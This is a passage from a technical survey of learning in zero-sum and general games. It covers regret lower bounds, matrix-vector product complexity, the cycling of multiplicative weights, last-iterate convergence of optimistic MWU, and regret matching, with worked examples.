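Because of the zero averages, later additions don't change the losses and gains the players have already seen. A deterministic algorithm therefore makes the same moves when run from the start on the finished matrix. Column $j^*$ has $u_t(j^*)=1$ in every round, so its entries never change and it always gains 1/2. Row $i^*$ has $v_t(i^*)=1$ in every round. Its additions telescope to $\tfrac16(u_k(j)-1)$, so it never loses more than 1/2, and it loses exactly 1/3 against each of the column player's first $k$ mixes. The pair $(i^*,j^*)$ is an equilibrium with value 1/2. In each of the first $k$ rounds, the difference between column $j^*$'s gain of 1/2 and row $i^*$'s loss of 1/3 adds 1/6 to the sum of the regrets.

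A single round of this on a four-by-four game, with both players starting from the uniform mix and both vectors equal to (1, 1, −1, −1), gives the following losses:

| Row player's loss | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Row 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Row 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Row 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The row player sees losses of 1/3 for the first two rows and 2/3 for the others. The column player sees a gain of 1/2 for every column, so it learns nothing about which columns to avoid.

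The logarithm comes from the number of rounds $i^*$ and $j^*$ can survive. If a player uses a uniform mix, at most half of the numbers in the new vector can be 1, since the rest must balance them. Tsuchiya shows that the construction can keep about half of the surviving strategies at 1 in each round, whatever mixes the player uses. Starting from 1,000 strategies, it can keep at least 500, 249, 123, 60, 28, 11 and finally 2 of them, so it lasts seven rounds. The sum of the regrets is then at least $7/6\approx1.17$, and no deterministic method can guarantee average strategies with an exploitability of 0.01 in fewer than 117 rounds. Optimistic MWU guarantees this in 1,430 rounds. The two bounds have the same order of growth, but these figures differ by a factor of about 12.

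The bound rises to order $\sqrt{\ln m\ln n}$ when the players have different numbers of strategies, provided the smaller number is not tiny compared with the logarithm of the larger. The proof replaces the single strategy on the smaller side with a mix of columns that the construction adjusts in each round. Some such condition is needed, because with only two columns the players can spend one round on each, read off the whole matrix from the row player's losses, and play an equilibrium from then on. Neither player's regret then exceeds 2, however many rows there are. The construction does not carry over to algorithms that randomise internally, because the matrix would then depend on their random choices. Tsuchiya obtained the construction's final form with the AI model GPT-6 Astra, then revised it substantially and verified the proofs.

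### Counting matrix-vector products

Each round of full-information self-play uses two matrix-vector products, one to compute the row player's losses $MQ_t$ and one to compute the column player's gains from $P_t$. If the aim is only to find an approximate equilibrium, the question is how many such pairs of products any method needs. The method may output any strategies, and the quality of its earlier play does not matter.

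For a long time the best known bound on the number of matrix-vector products was of order $\sqrt{\ln m\ln n}/\varepsilon$, due to Arkadi Nemirovski in 2004 and Yurii Nesterov in 2005. Optimistic MWU with unequal learning rates reaches the same order. *Solving Zero-Sum Games with Fewer Matrix-Vector Products* (2025) was the first to improve the exponent, with a deterministic method that needs about $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ products. Karmarkar, O'Carroll and Sidford (2026), in *Solving Matrix Games with Near-Optimal Matvec Complexity*, lowered this to about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$. Guy Kornowski and Ohad Shamir first proved a lower bound of about $\varepsilon^{-2/5}$, then raised it to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ for deterministic methods in games with enough strategies, which settles the exponent for those methods.

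| Method or limit | Products, without constants and logarithms | Same, for an exploitability of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemirovski, Nesterov, optimistic MWU | $\varepsilon^{-1}$ | 10,000 |
| Method of 2025 | $\varepsilon^{-8/9}$ | 3,600 |
| Karmarkar and colleagues | $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ | 460 |
| Kornowski and Shamir's lower bound | $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ | 460 |

The last column compares only the powers, since the omitted factors differ between methods. At an exploitability of 0.01, the powers are 100 for optimistic MWU and 22 for the 2026 method. The logarithmic factors could easily reverse a difference of that size, so optimistic MWU may well remain the better choice at moderate accuracy.

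The faster methods are consistent with Tsuchiya's bound on regret. The exploitability of average strategies depends on every round played, and in the hard game the first few rounds add a fixed amount to the players' total regret. Averaging over $T$ rounds reduces that amount only to a multiple of $1/T$. An algorithm that may discard its early rounds can reach an exploitability of about $T^{-3/2}$ after $T$ products.

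A player can read the whole matrix in $\min\{m,n\}$ matrix-vector products by trying its pure strategies one at a time. With 1,000 strategies per player, this takes 1,000 products, fewer than the 1,430 rounds optimistic MWU needs for an exploitability of 0.01. But the player must then solve the game, so the product count understates the work. With 100,000 strategies per player, optimistic MWU needs about 2,350 rounds, far fewer than the 100,000 products needed to read the matrix.

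Lower bounds that grow with the number of strategies have been hard to find. *Towards Characterizing the First-order Query Complexity of Learning (Approximate) Nash Equilibria* (2023) proved that finding an exact equilibrium of a game with $K$ strategies per player takes at least $K/2-1$ queries, but its bound for approximate equilibria applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at most $1/K^4$. It also showed that a single query can reveal the whole matrix if the entries come from a known countable set, which explains part of the difficulty. For instance, if the entries are 0 and 1, a player can give the columns probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and the binary digits of each row's loss, after rescaling, are that row's entries.

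Tsuchiya's construction gives a lower bound of $\tfrac1{48}\log_2\min\{m,n\}$ queries, the first that grows with the number of strategies while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. The bound exceeds one query only when both players have more than $2^{48}$ strategies, so it is interesting for its growth rate, which matches that of the upper bound when $m=n$.

### More than two players

In a zero-sum game the sum of the regrets cannot be negative, so a bound on the sum also bounds each player's regret. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) point out in *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* that in general games one player's negative regret can offset another's large positive regret, so progress there was slower. Syrgkanis and colleagues had bounded each player's regret at order $T^{1/4}$, and Chen and Peng improved this to $T^{1/6}$ for two players using optimistic MWU. The table continues from 2021,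 when Constantinos Daskalakis, Maxwell Fishelson and Noah Golowich first removed the power of $T$. Liu and colleagues removed $T$ altogether in August 2026 with forecasts based on many past rounds, and Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026) independently did the same with a smaller bound in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*. Soleymani and Piliouras used a variant of regret matching that needs only the latest loss vector. Their bound depends much less on the number of players, but its constant is large. For two players with a thousand strategies each, it is about 1,200, which plain MWU's bound reaches only after about 420,000 rounds.

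| Year | Rule | Order of each player's regret with $N$ players, up to $d$ strategies each |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Optimistic MWU | $N\ln d\,\ln^4T$ |
| 2022 | Optimistic rule with a logarithmic penalty | $Nd\ln T$ |
| 2025 | Optimistic MWU with an adaptive learning rate | $N\ln^2d\,\ln T$ |
| 2026 | Liu and colleagues | $N^{21}\ln^4d$ |
| 2026 | Abbadi and colleagues | $N^3\ln^2d$ |
| 2026 | Soleymani and Piliouras | $\sqrt N\ln d$ |

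Optimistic MWU with a fixed learning rate has done nearly as well. Ha (2026), in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, proved a bound of order $\sqrt N\ln d\,\ln T$ for a rate proportional to $1/(\sqrt N\ln T)$. Ha (2026), in *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*, then showed that a small enough rate keeps regret below a constant for every $T$, but the proof gives no formula for how that constant depends on the size of the game. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) asks whether this constant can be polynomial in the numbers of players and strategies, and notes that an exponential constant would be weaker than the logarithmic bound at any practical horizon. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) later reports that regret under fixed rates can be exponential in $Nd$, and restores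 a constant bound by adapting the learning rate during play.

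## What the strategies do from round to round

When two MWU players have low regret, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Under plain MWU, however, their current strategies, the mixes they use in a given round, typically circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. Under optimistic MWU, the current strategies drift toward the equilibrium instead, but in some games they still take extremely long to settle.

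### Matching pennies, round by round

This example uses matching pennies again, but the row player now loses 1 if the coins match and 0 if they differ. Both players run plain MWU with $\eta=1$ and update simultaneously. The row player starts with probability 0.6 on heads and the column player with 0.5.

In round 1, heads and tails each have an expected loss of 0.5 for the row player, so its mix stays the same. The column player would gain 0.6 with heads and 0.4 with tails, so it multiplies its ratio of heads to tails by $e^{0.2}$, which raises its probability of heads to 0.55. In round 2, heads therefore has a slightly higher expected loss than tails for the row player, whose probability of heads falls to 0.576 in round 3. The column player wants to match and the row player wants to differ, so each keeps adjusting to the mix the other has just played.

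The table lists the rounds in which one player's heads probability reaches a peak or a trough. In this game, exploitability is the sum of the distances between each player's heads probability and one half.

| Round | Row player, heads | Column player, heads | Row average so far | Column average so far | Exploitability, current | Exploitability, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
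| 5 | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.553 | 0.586 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.490 | 0.472 | 0.578 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 12 | 0.573 | 0.222 | 0.454 | 0.482 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 0.853 | 0.638 | 0.540 | 0.466 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.344 | 0.918 | 0.553 | 0.547 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| 24 | 0.039 | 0.442 | 0.476 | 0.573 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 29 | 0.511 | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.490 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 35 | 0.993 | 0.503 | 0.514 | 0.434 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

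The first cycle takes about 14 rounds and the second about 20. Each swing is wider than the last, and by round 35 the row player plays heads 99% of the time. Exploitability is sometimes much higher in rounds not listed, reaching 0.85 in round 33 because both players' mixes are lopsided. The averages stay within 0.09 of one half from round 5 on, but approach it slowly.

### Why play moves outward

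In matching pennies, the sum of the two players' KL divergences from equilibrium never falls under plain MWU, and here it rises from 0.02 in round 1 to 1.82 in round 35. *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey and Piliouras, 2018) proves that the sum never falls in any zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the strategies. As the divergence from such an equilibrium grows, play moves towards the boundary, where at least one strategy has probability zero. The result also covers players with different learning rates, rates that decrease over time, and other forms of follow-the-regularised-leader such as gradient descent.

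If no equilibrium uses all the strategies, the probability of playing the unused ones falls toward zero first. For example, if rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that loses to everything, both players soon almost never play it. Their mix of the other three moves then spirals outward as before.

In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung independently calculated how fast the divergence grows when $\eta$ is constant. Each round it increases by roughly $\eta^2$ times the sum of the two players' loss variances, each taken under the player's own mix. A short proof by contradiction then shows that the divergence grows without limit. Suppose it stayed below some limit forever. Play would then remain in a region that touches neither the boundary nor the equilibrium, since it started away from the equilibrium and the divergence never falls.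 In such a region the variance is always above some positive number, so the divergence would grow by at least a fixed amount every round and eventually pass the limit.

Cheung also showed that if the equilibrium is unique and uses all the strategies, and $\eta$ is small enough, at least two probabilities fall below any given level infinitely often and also recover above a fixed level infinitely often. The players therefore do not get stuck at one edge. If a strategy's probability stayed tiny forever, they would in effect be playing a smaller game with a different value, but their long-run average loss has to be close to the value of the original game. In matching pennies with payoffs of $\pm1$ and $\eta$ below 1/7, the probabilities recover to at least 1/7.

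The outward drift comes from playing in separate rounds. In the continuous-time version of MWU, called the replicator dynamic, the players adjust at every instant:

$$\frac{dP(i)}{dt}=P(i)\,\bigl(M(P,Q)-M(i,Q)\bigr).$$

The sum of the divergences then stays exactly constant if the equilibrium uses all the strategies. In that case, every probability remains above a fixed positive level, and play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. In the matching pennies example, $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$ stays at 0.06, where $p$ and $q$ are the heads probabilities. The pair moves around a closed curve, and both probabilities stay between 0.4 and 0.6.

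MWU approximates this curve with steps that are straight in the players' log odds. Each step follows the direction of the curve at its starting point, so it ends slightly outside the curve. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, each round multiplies the distance from the equilibrium, measured in log odds, by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2/4}$. A smaller learning rate $\eta$ slows this growth but does not stop it. At $\eta=1$ the distance grows by 12% a round and doubles in about six rounds. At $\eta=0.1$ it grows by 0.125% a round and doubles in about 555 rounds.

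### Small differences at the start

Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, proved that plain MWU in zero-sum games is also chaotic, which means that tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. They tracked how the volume of a set of starting points changes in the space of cumulative payoffs.

In matching pennies the calculation takes two lines. Write $a$ and $b$ for the log odds of heads for the row and column player. One round sends

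$$a\to a-\eta\tanh(b/2),\qquad b\to b+\eta\tanh(a/2),$$

and the determinant of the matrix of derivatives, which is the factor by which a small area grows, is $1+4\eta^2\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$. The factor is always above 1. At $\eta=1$ an area near the equilibrium grows by 25% in a round, and to about nine times its size in ten rounds. When one player shows heads 99.3% of the time and the other half the time, the area grows by only 0.7%.

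For a general zero-sum game, the factor is $1+C\eta^2$ plus higher-order terms. Cheung and Piliouras show that $C$ is the variance of a combination of payoffs, so it is never negative. It is zero only in trivial games, where each player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. As long as all probabilities stay above some fixed level and $\eta$ is small, volume grows exponentially, and an initial error doubles within order $1/\eta^2$ rounds. Two runs that differ only in the rounding of their starting weights can end up on different parts of the circle.

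The same calculation gives a second proof that play approaches the boundary. Each cumulative payoff changes by a bounded amount per round, so the volume of the set can grow at most polynomially in $t$. Exponential growth would soon exceed that limit, so play from some starting points in the set must leave the interior. The argument also works for learning rates that fall like $1/\sqrt t$, and it does not require the equilibrium to use every strategy.

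### Players who sample their moves

So far each player has reacted to the opponent's mixed strategy. In actual play, each player reacts to the coin the opponent shows, so the players leave equilibrium even if they start exactly there. The first coin favours one side, which shifts the log odds, and the update has no tendency to return them to equilibrium.

Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras (2021), in *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games*, analysed this case, in which each player still learns what each of its strategies would have lost against the sampled move. If the equilibrium uses all strategies with rational probabilities, the share of rounds that the players spend in any region away from the boundary of the strategy space tends to zero. Their main theorem shows that, for a small constant $\eta$, in nearly all two-player games, the players spend almost all of their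 time close to pure strategies. They therefore also spend little time in the middle of an edge, where a player still mixes two moves out of three.

In the simulation, which uses $\eta=0.1$, both players of matching pennies start by playing heads and tails with equal probability. Within 3,000 rounds, their strategies concentrate near the four corners of the strategy square, where each player chooses one side almost every time. They move mostly clockwise from one corner to the next, and a player's probability of choosing a given side takes about six rounds to rise from 37.5% to 62.5%.

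With a fixed learning rate, the worst-case bound allows regret to grow linearly with the number of rounds. But a player in a corner hardly changes its mix, and a round without change adds almost nothing to regret, so Bailey and colleagues expected slower growth. They tested this on 90 random games with 10, 20 or 40 strategies per player, running each for 20,000 rounds. They fitted regret to a power of $t$ and found exponents between 0.33 and 0.73, most of them near one half, which no theorem yet explains.

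### Why the averages still converge

This is consistent with the guarantee for average strategies. The average position of a point circling a centre can approach that centre even if the circle widens, as long as its radius grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

In matching pennies, the exploitability of the averages depends only on how far the players' log odds have moved from their starting values, divided by the number of rounds. At $\eta=1$, the peak log odds grow by a little under 1 each time a player switches sides and reach about $\sqrt{2T}$ after $T$ rounds, so the exploitability of the averages is about $1/\sqrt{2T}$. This is 0.02 after 1,000 rounds and 0.007 after 10,000. By then, the current strategies are almost always close to pure.

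Matching pennies is a favourable case. For a fixed $\eta$, the general regret bound guarantees only that the exploitability of the averages ends up at most $\eta/4$, and Cheung notes that it is unclear whether the averages converge in every game. If the players tune the rate to the length of the game or lower it over time, the averages converge fully, but the current strategies still drift.

### Optimistic MWU pulls play inward

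With optimistic MWU and $\eta=1$ in the same game from the same start, the two players' probabilities of heads are 0.380 and 0.509 in round 5. Both are within 0.04 of one half by round 10 and within 0.003 by round 20, when the plain MWU players are at 0.344 and 0.918.

The forecast turns each step slightly inward, because each player reacts to where the opponent is about to be. Near the equilibrium, and for $\eta$ up to 1, the distance in log odds shrinks in the long run by the factor

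$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\sqrt{1-\eta^2}}{2}}$$

per round. At $\eta=0.1$ it shrinks by 0.125% a round, which is the rate at which it grows under plain MWU. Cheung and Piliouras (2020), in *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, applied their volume analysis to both rules and found that optimistic MWU contracts volume in zero-sum games where plain MWU expands it.

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, proved that the current strategies of optimistic MWU, which papers call the last iterate, converge to the equilibrium in any zero-sum game where it is unique, provided $\eta$ is small enough. Far from the equilibrium, the KL divergence from the equilibrium falls by an amount of order $\eta^3$ each round, so play must eventually come close. Once play is close, the update is a contraction, which brings nearby points closer together as in the calculation above, so the strategies converge.

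This result gives no useful speed. Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues supplied one in 2021. Under the same assumption of a unique equilibrium, the divergence eventually shrinks by a constant factor every round, which is far faster than any power of $1/T$. But the factor depends on the game. Let $\delta$ be the smallest positive probability in the equilibrium. As Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, write out the bound, it has the form

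$$e^{1/\delta}\cdot\exp\bigl(-e^{-1/\delta}\,T\bigr),$$

apart from constants. With $\delta=0.1$, $e^{1/\delta}$ is about 22,000. With $\delta=0.05$ it is about 485 million, and the divergence needs roughly that many rounds to fall by a factor of $e$. The assumption of uniqueness is also restrictive. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) points out that games built from human preferences between responses typically have infinitely many equilibria.

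### A two-by-two game with arbitrarily slow convergence

For three years it was possible that the exponential constants came from the proof and that optimistic MWU was in fact fast. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, ruled this out with a very small game:

| Row player's loss | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
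| Row 1 | $1/2+\delta$ | $1/2$ |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

At equilibrium the row player almost always uses Row 1, with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, and the column player uses Column 1 slightly less than half the time. In any round, Column 1 can be better than Column 2 by at most $\delta$, while Column 2 can be better than Column 1 by up to 1. Starting from uniform mixes, play goes through three stages. The figures below are rough estimates for $\delta=0.01$ and $\eta=0.1$.

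1. Column 2 gains more at first, so the column player moves towards it, and the row player moves to Row 1 in response. When Row 1 reaches its equilibrium probability of 0.99, the column player uses Column 1 only about 8% of the time.
2. Column 1 is now the better column, but by at most 0.01 a round. The column player needs about 2,500 rounds to climb back to half and half. Row 1 loses less than Row 2 in every one of these rounds, and its lead in cumulative loss grows to more than 600 points.
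3. The column player passes the equilibrium, and from then on Row 2 is the better row. It has to make up more than 600 points, at no more than half a point a round, so the row player stays on Row 1 for about another 2,500 rounds. Meanwhile Column 1 keeps gaining slightly more than Column 2, and the column player goes on to use it about 92% of the time.

After about 5,000 rounds, exploitability is about 0.43. Later cycles are smaller, and play eventually converges. But halving $\delta$ doubles the length of the first cycle without reducing the overshoot, so for any number of rounds, some value of $\delta$ leaves the players far from equilibrium at that point. Therefore, no bound on the exploitability of the current strategies that depends only on the number of strategies and the number of rounds can shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

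Cai and colleagues trace the slowness to the rule giving equal weight to old and recent losses. Early in the second stage, the row player already plays Row 1 with probability practically 1, but Row 1's accumulated advantage keeps growing, and the mix can't change visibly until that advantage is gone. In their simulation of such a game, the probability of the other row fell so low that they calculated with 1,000 digits. Optimistic gradient descent stores the current mix, not the history. Once the probability of Row 1 reaches 1, the projection back to a probability distribution discards any further advantage, so the player can respond as soon as Row 2 becomes better. The exploitability of optimistic gradient descent falls like $1/\sqrt T$ in every game, with a constant that depends polynomially on the number of strategies and the size of the payoffs.

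The same difficulty affects optimistic follow-the-regularised-leader with other common penalties, including the squared Euclidean length. Copying the strategies extends the result to larger games. The theorem assumes a fixed learning rate, but Cai and colleagues conjecture that a decreasing rate does not help, because it makes the players slower to undo an old lead. In their simulations with an adaptive rate, the cycles are smaller but take longer to complete.

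*Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) studies a variant in which each player first computes a near-best reply to the opponent's latest mixed strategy, and both players then update against these replies. This variant reaches an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium after a number of rounds of order $\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\varepsilon$, with a constant that depends on the number of strategies but not on the payoff matrix.

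### The best round and a random round

A program that can compute exploitability can keep the best pair of strategies it has seen, so the final round does not need to be good. In *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2025) asked whether optimistic MWU does better by this weaker standard, and by an intermediate one, the expected exploitability of a round picked at random.

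In the two-by-two game above, exploitability stays above a constant for a block of about $1/\delta$ rounds, which begins after at most about $\frac1\delta\ln\frac1\delta$ rounds. The block therefore makes up a share of order $1/\ln(1/\delta)$ of all rounds up to its end. If $\delta$ is chosen to suit $T$, the average exploitability over $T$ rounds, which is the expected exploitability in a random round, can be as large as a constant divided by $\ln T$. No guarantee on this average can shrink like a power of $T$, and bringing it down to $\varepsilon$ can take a number of rounds exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

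Exploitability is much lower in the best round. For two-by-two games with an equilibrium that uses all strategies, Cai and colleagues prove that the best round's exploitability falls at a rate of $T^{-1/6}$, whatever the payoffs. Early on, play passes through a round with exploitability of order $\delta$. Over a longer run, the average exploitability is at most of order $T^{-1/4}\delta^{-1/2}$. The first bound is better when $\delta$ is small and the second when it is large, so the worst case is where the two are equal, at $\delta=T^{-1/6}$.

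Before this result, researchers had treated the best round and a random round as nearly the same, because optimistic gradient descent has a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ by all three standards.

### Where the energy goes

The 2026 paper by Lazarsfeld and colleagues explains both the convergence and its slowness with a single quantity. They define the energy of a state as the logarithm of the sum of the exponential weights, added up over the two players. If the equilibrium uses all strategies, a change in energy equals the change in the total KL divergence from the equilibrium. The energy is constant in continuous time and never falls under plain MWU. Under optimistic MWU with a small $\eta$, it falls every round, by an amount between 1/20 and 5/4 of

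$$\eta^2\,\bigl(\text{variance of the row player's losses}+\text{variance of the column player's gains}\bigr),$$

where each variance is taken under the player's own mix. This is nearly Cheung's formula for plain MWU with the sign reversed.

A player who puts almost all its probability on one strategy has almost no variance, so the energy barely falls while play is near the boundary. In the slow two-by-two game, the row player plays an almost pure strategy during the second and third stages, and the column player's two options differ by at most $\delta$, so the energy falls by at most about $\eta^2\delta^2/3$ a round. The two stages last about $5/(\eta\delta)$ rounds and together lower the energy by an amount of order $\eta\delta$, out of an initial excess of about 0.6. The players therefore reach the far side of the equilibrium with almost all the energy they had before.

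From this account, Lazarsfeld and colleagues derive a faster rate than Wei and colleagues did, without the leading factor $e^{1/\delta}$. They also prove a lower bound with the same kind of dependence on $\delta$, so the exponential constant is not an artifact of the proof. For two-by-two games, they improve the best-round rate from $T^{-1/6}$ to $T^{-1/2}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. After a million rounds, these powers are 0.1 and 0.001. They conjecture that the same rate holds in larger games.

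The improved rate applies only to exploitability. For every $T$ there is a two-by-two game in which the strategies of all $T$ rounds stay at least a fixed distance from the equilibrium, measured by KL divergence or by the difference in probabilities. When an equilibrium lies close to a corner, a pair of strategies can be far from it and still leave both players with little to gain from deviating. The best round is therefore reliable for a user who needs a strategy that is hard to beat, but not for one who needs the equilibrium probabilities.

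### Playing the running average

The idea from *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that Zhang adapted to bandit feedback, playing the running average of a private algorithm's hidden mixes, is simpler when players see the loss of every strategy. They can then recover the losses between the hidden mixes exactly. In round $t$ each player does the following:

1. Play the mean of its first $t$ hidden mixes, and observe the vector of losses $\bar\ell_t$.
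2. Compute $\ell_t=t\,\bar\ell_t-(t-1)\,\bar\ell_{t-1}$.
3. Pass $\ell_t$ to the private algorithm as if it were the observed loss.

Losses are linear in the opponent's mix, so $\bar\ell_t$ is the mean of the losses against the opponent's first $t$ hidden mixes. The subtraction in step 2 removes all but the last of these losses. For example, if the column player's first two hidden mixes in matching pennies put probabilities 0.5 and 0.5498 on heads, it plays heads with their average probability, 0.5249, in round 2. This is also the row player's observed loss for heads. The row player computes $2\cdot0.5249-0.5=0.5498$, the loss against the second hidden mix. By induction, the private algorithms receive exactly the losses they would have received by playing each other directly, so the players' actual strategies are the averages of the strategies from ordinary self-play.

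Any bound for averages now applies to the current strategy. With optimistic MWU, $\eta=1$ and a thousand strategies per player, exploitability is at most about $14.3/t$ in every round $t$, even if the equilibrium has tiny probabilities or is not unique. The players also do well compared with the best reply in each separate round, which no learner can guarantee against an arbitrary opponent. Over 10,000 rounds, a player's total shortfall from its best replies is at most about 108.

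The guarantee for every round matters because, if only the final round $T$ counted, a player could run plain MWU for $T-1$ rounds and then play the average once. Some earlier methods need to know $T$ in advance, and their guarantee covers only that round.

The reduction has three limitations. It requires losses that are linear in the opponent's strategy, as they are in matrix games. Step 2 also multiplies any error in the observed losses by $t$, so an error of 0.001 in round 1,000 becomes an error of about 1 in the reconstructed loss. A player who sees only sampled moves therefore has to average many samples before reconstructing the loss. Finally, the reconstruction assumes the opponent follows the same procedure. In case the opponent does not, a player can track its own regret and switch to a standard no-regret algorithm when the regret exceeds what cooperative play allows, which keeps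 its regret of order $\sqrt T$.

### When the current strategy matters

Someone who has the matrix of a game and wants an approximate equilibrium can use the average strategies and ignore most of the round-to-round behaviour. Under plain MWU, a rise in the exploitability of the current strategies is normal and not a programming error.

The current strategy matters when players compete while they learn, as bidders and goalkeepers do. In round 33 of the matching pennies example, a player using MWU's current mix shows heads 98% of the time. An opponent who notices can exploit this, even though the average probability of heads over the rounds so far is close to one half.

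Convergence of the current strategy also matters when averaging is impractical. Tables of probabilities are easy to average, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not generally average their strategies. Someone who trains a network by self-play must either store many past versions and pick one at random for each game, or use a method whose current strategy is good. This is one reason researchers who align language models through preference games are interested in optimistic MWU. However, if an equilibrium gives some strategy a very small probability, as in the slow game, optimistic MWU can appear to have settled, with one player nearly pure for thousands of rounds, before the strategies move away again.

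## Regret matching and poker solvers compared with MWU

MWU is the usual baseline in papers that prove regret bounds, but not in papers that measure how fast a program solves poker. The regret-bound papers compare against plain MWU's rate of $\sqrt{T\ln m}$ against an arbitrary opponent. Soleymani and Piliouras put MWU in the first row of their comparison of learning rules, and six of the eight earlier rules below it match that rate. Their own rule, a form of regret matching, also matches it once they add a safeguard that adjusts its learning rate, but its regret bound is much larger. For a thousand strategies and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 7,500, while MWU's is 186. Researchers also use MWU to model players who learn, as *Game Manipulators* (2023) does in a study of binding contracts, on the ground that it is the most-studied no-regret algorithm. For self-play, the baseline is now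 the $1/T$ rate of optimistic MWU.

Experiments on poker-like games rarely include MWU. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compares its solvers with seven others, all versions of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) tests three rules from the regret matching family and one form of gradient descent. Neither paper tests MWU. Some experiments, mostly older, do compare MWU or a close relative with regret matching inside a solver.

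### One update by hand

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced regret matching in 2000. For each row, the player keeps a running total of how much less that row would have lost than the player did:

$$R_t(i)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\bigl(M(P_s,Q_s)-M(i,Q_s)\bigr).$$

The largest of these totals is the player's regret. In the next round, the player uses each row in proportion to its total and ignores the rows whose total is negative:

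$$P_{t+1}(i)=\frac{\max(R_t(i),0)}{\sum_k\max(R_t(k),0)}.$$

If no action has positive total regret, the player can use any mix of actions, and the uniform mix is a common choice. Regret matching+, which Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, differs from regret matching only in resetting negative totals to zero after every round.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes uniformly in the first round against Rock has an expected loss of 0.5, while Rock would have lost 0.5, Paper 0 and Scissors 1. The cumulative regrets for Rock, Paper and Scissors are therefore (0, 0.5, −0.5), so the player next plays only Paper. MWU with $\eta=0.5$ would play Paper with probability 0.42. If the opponent then plays Scissors, Paper loses 1, while Rock would have lost 0 and Scissors 0.5, which adds (1, 0, 0.5) to the regrets. Under regret matching, the totals become (1, 0.5, 0), and the player chooses Rock with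 probability 2/3 and Paper with probability 1/3. Regret matching+ had already reset the Scissors total to zero, so its totals become (1, 0.5, 0.5) and the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

The reset matters more after a long one-sided stretch. Suppose the opponent plays Rock ten times before switching to Scissors. Under regret matching, Rock's total falls to −4.5 during those ten rounds. It then rises by 1 each round, so the player keeps losing with Paper for five rounds. MWU also takes five rounds to give Rock the same weight as Paper. Regret matching+ keeps Rock's total at 0, so the player chooses Rock half the time after a single lost round.

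### A weaker bound, but no learning rate

The regret bound for regret matching follows from the sum of the squares of the positive totals. The player's mix is proportional to the positive totals, and the regrets of a single round average to zero under that mix. When one expands the square of the new totals, the cross term therefore vanishes, and the sum grows by at most the sum of the round's squared regrets. Each of those is at most 1, so the growth is at most $m$ a round, which gives

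$$R_T\le\sqrt{mT}.$$

With a thousand rows and 10,000 rounds, regret matching's bound is 3,162, which is 17 times MWU's bound of 186. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 takes 10 million rounds with regret matching and 34,500 with MWU. With three rows, regret matching's bound is 2.3 times MWU's.

On easy games the order can reverse. If one row out of a thousand never loses and the others always lose 1, regret matching plays uniformly once, finds the good row and stays there, with a total regret of 0.999. MWU at its worst-case learning rate has a regret of about 93. Here are the two sequences that showed the effect of MWU's learning rate, with regret matching added:

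| Regret after 1,000 rounds | Opponent always plays Rock | Alternating losses (two strategies) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret matching | 0.5 | 16 |
| MWU, $\eta=0.01$ | 109 | 1.5 |
| MWU, $\eta=0.1$ | 11 | 13 |
| MWU, $\eta=1$ | 1.4 | 123 |

No fixed learning rate lets MWU match regret matching on both. Zhang and colleagues' informal explanation is that regret matching+ behaves much like gradient descent with a learning rate of one over the sum of the totals. When the leader keeps changing, as in the alternating sequence, the totals grow like $\sqrt t$ and the steps shrink like $1/\sqrt t$, which is about what theory recommends. When nothing goes wrong, the totals stay small and the player can still move fast.

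Regret matching also doesn't depend on the scale of the losses. If the stakes in rock-paper-scissors rise a hundredfold, every regret total rises a hundredfold and the ratios between them don't change. After one round against Rock, an MWU player with $\eta=0.5$ would put almost all its probability on Paper at these higher stakes, but 0.334 at a hundredth of the original stakes.

### One small learner at each decision point

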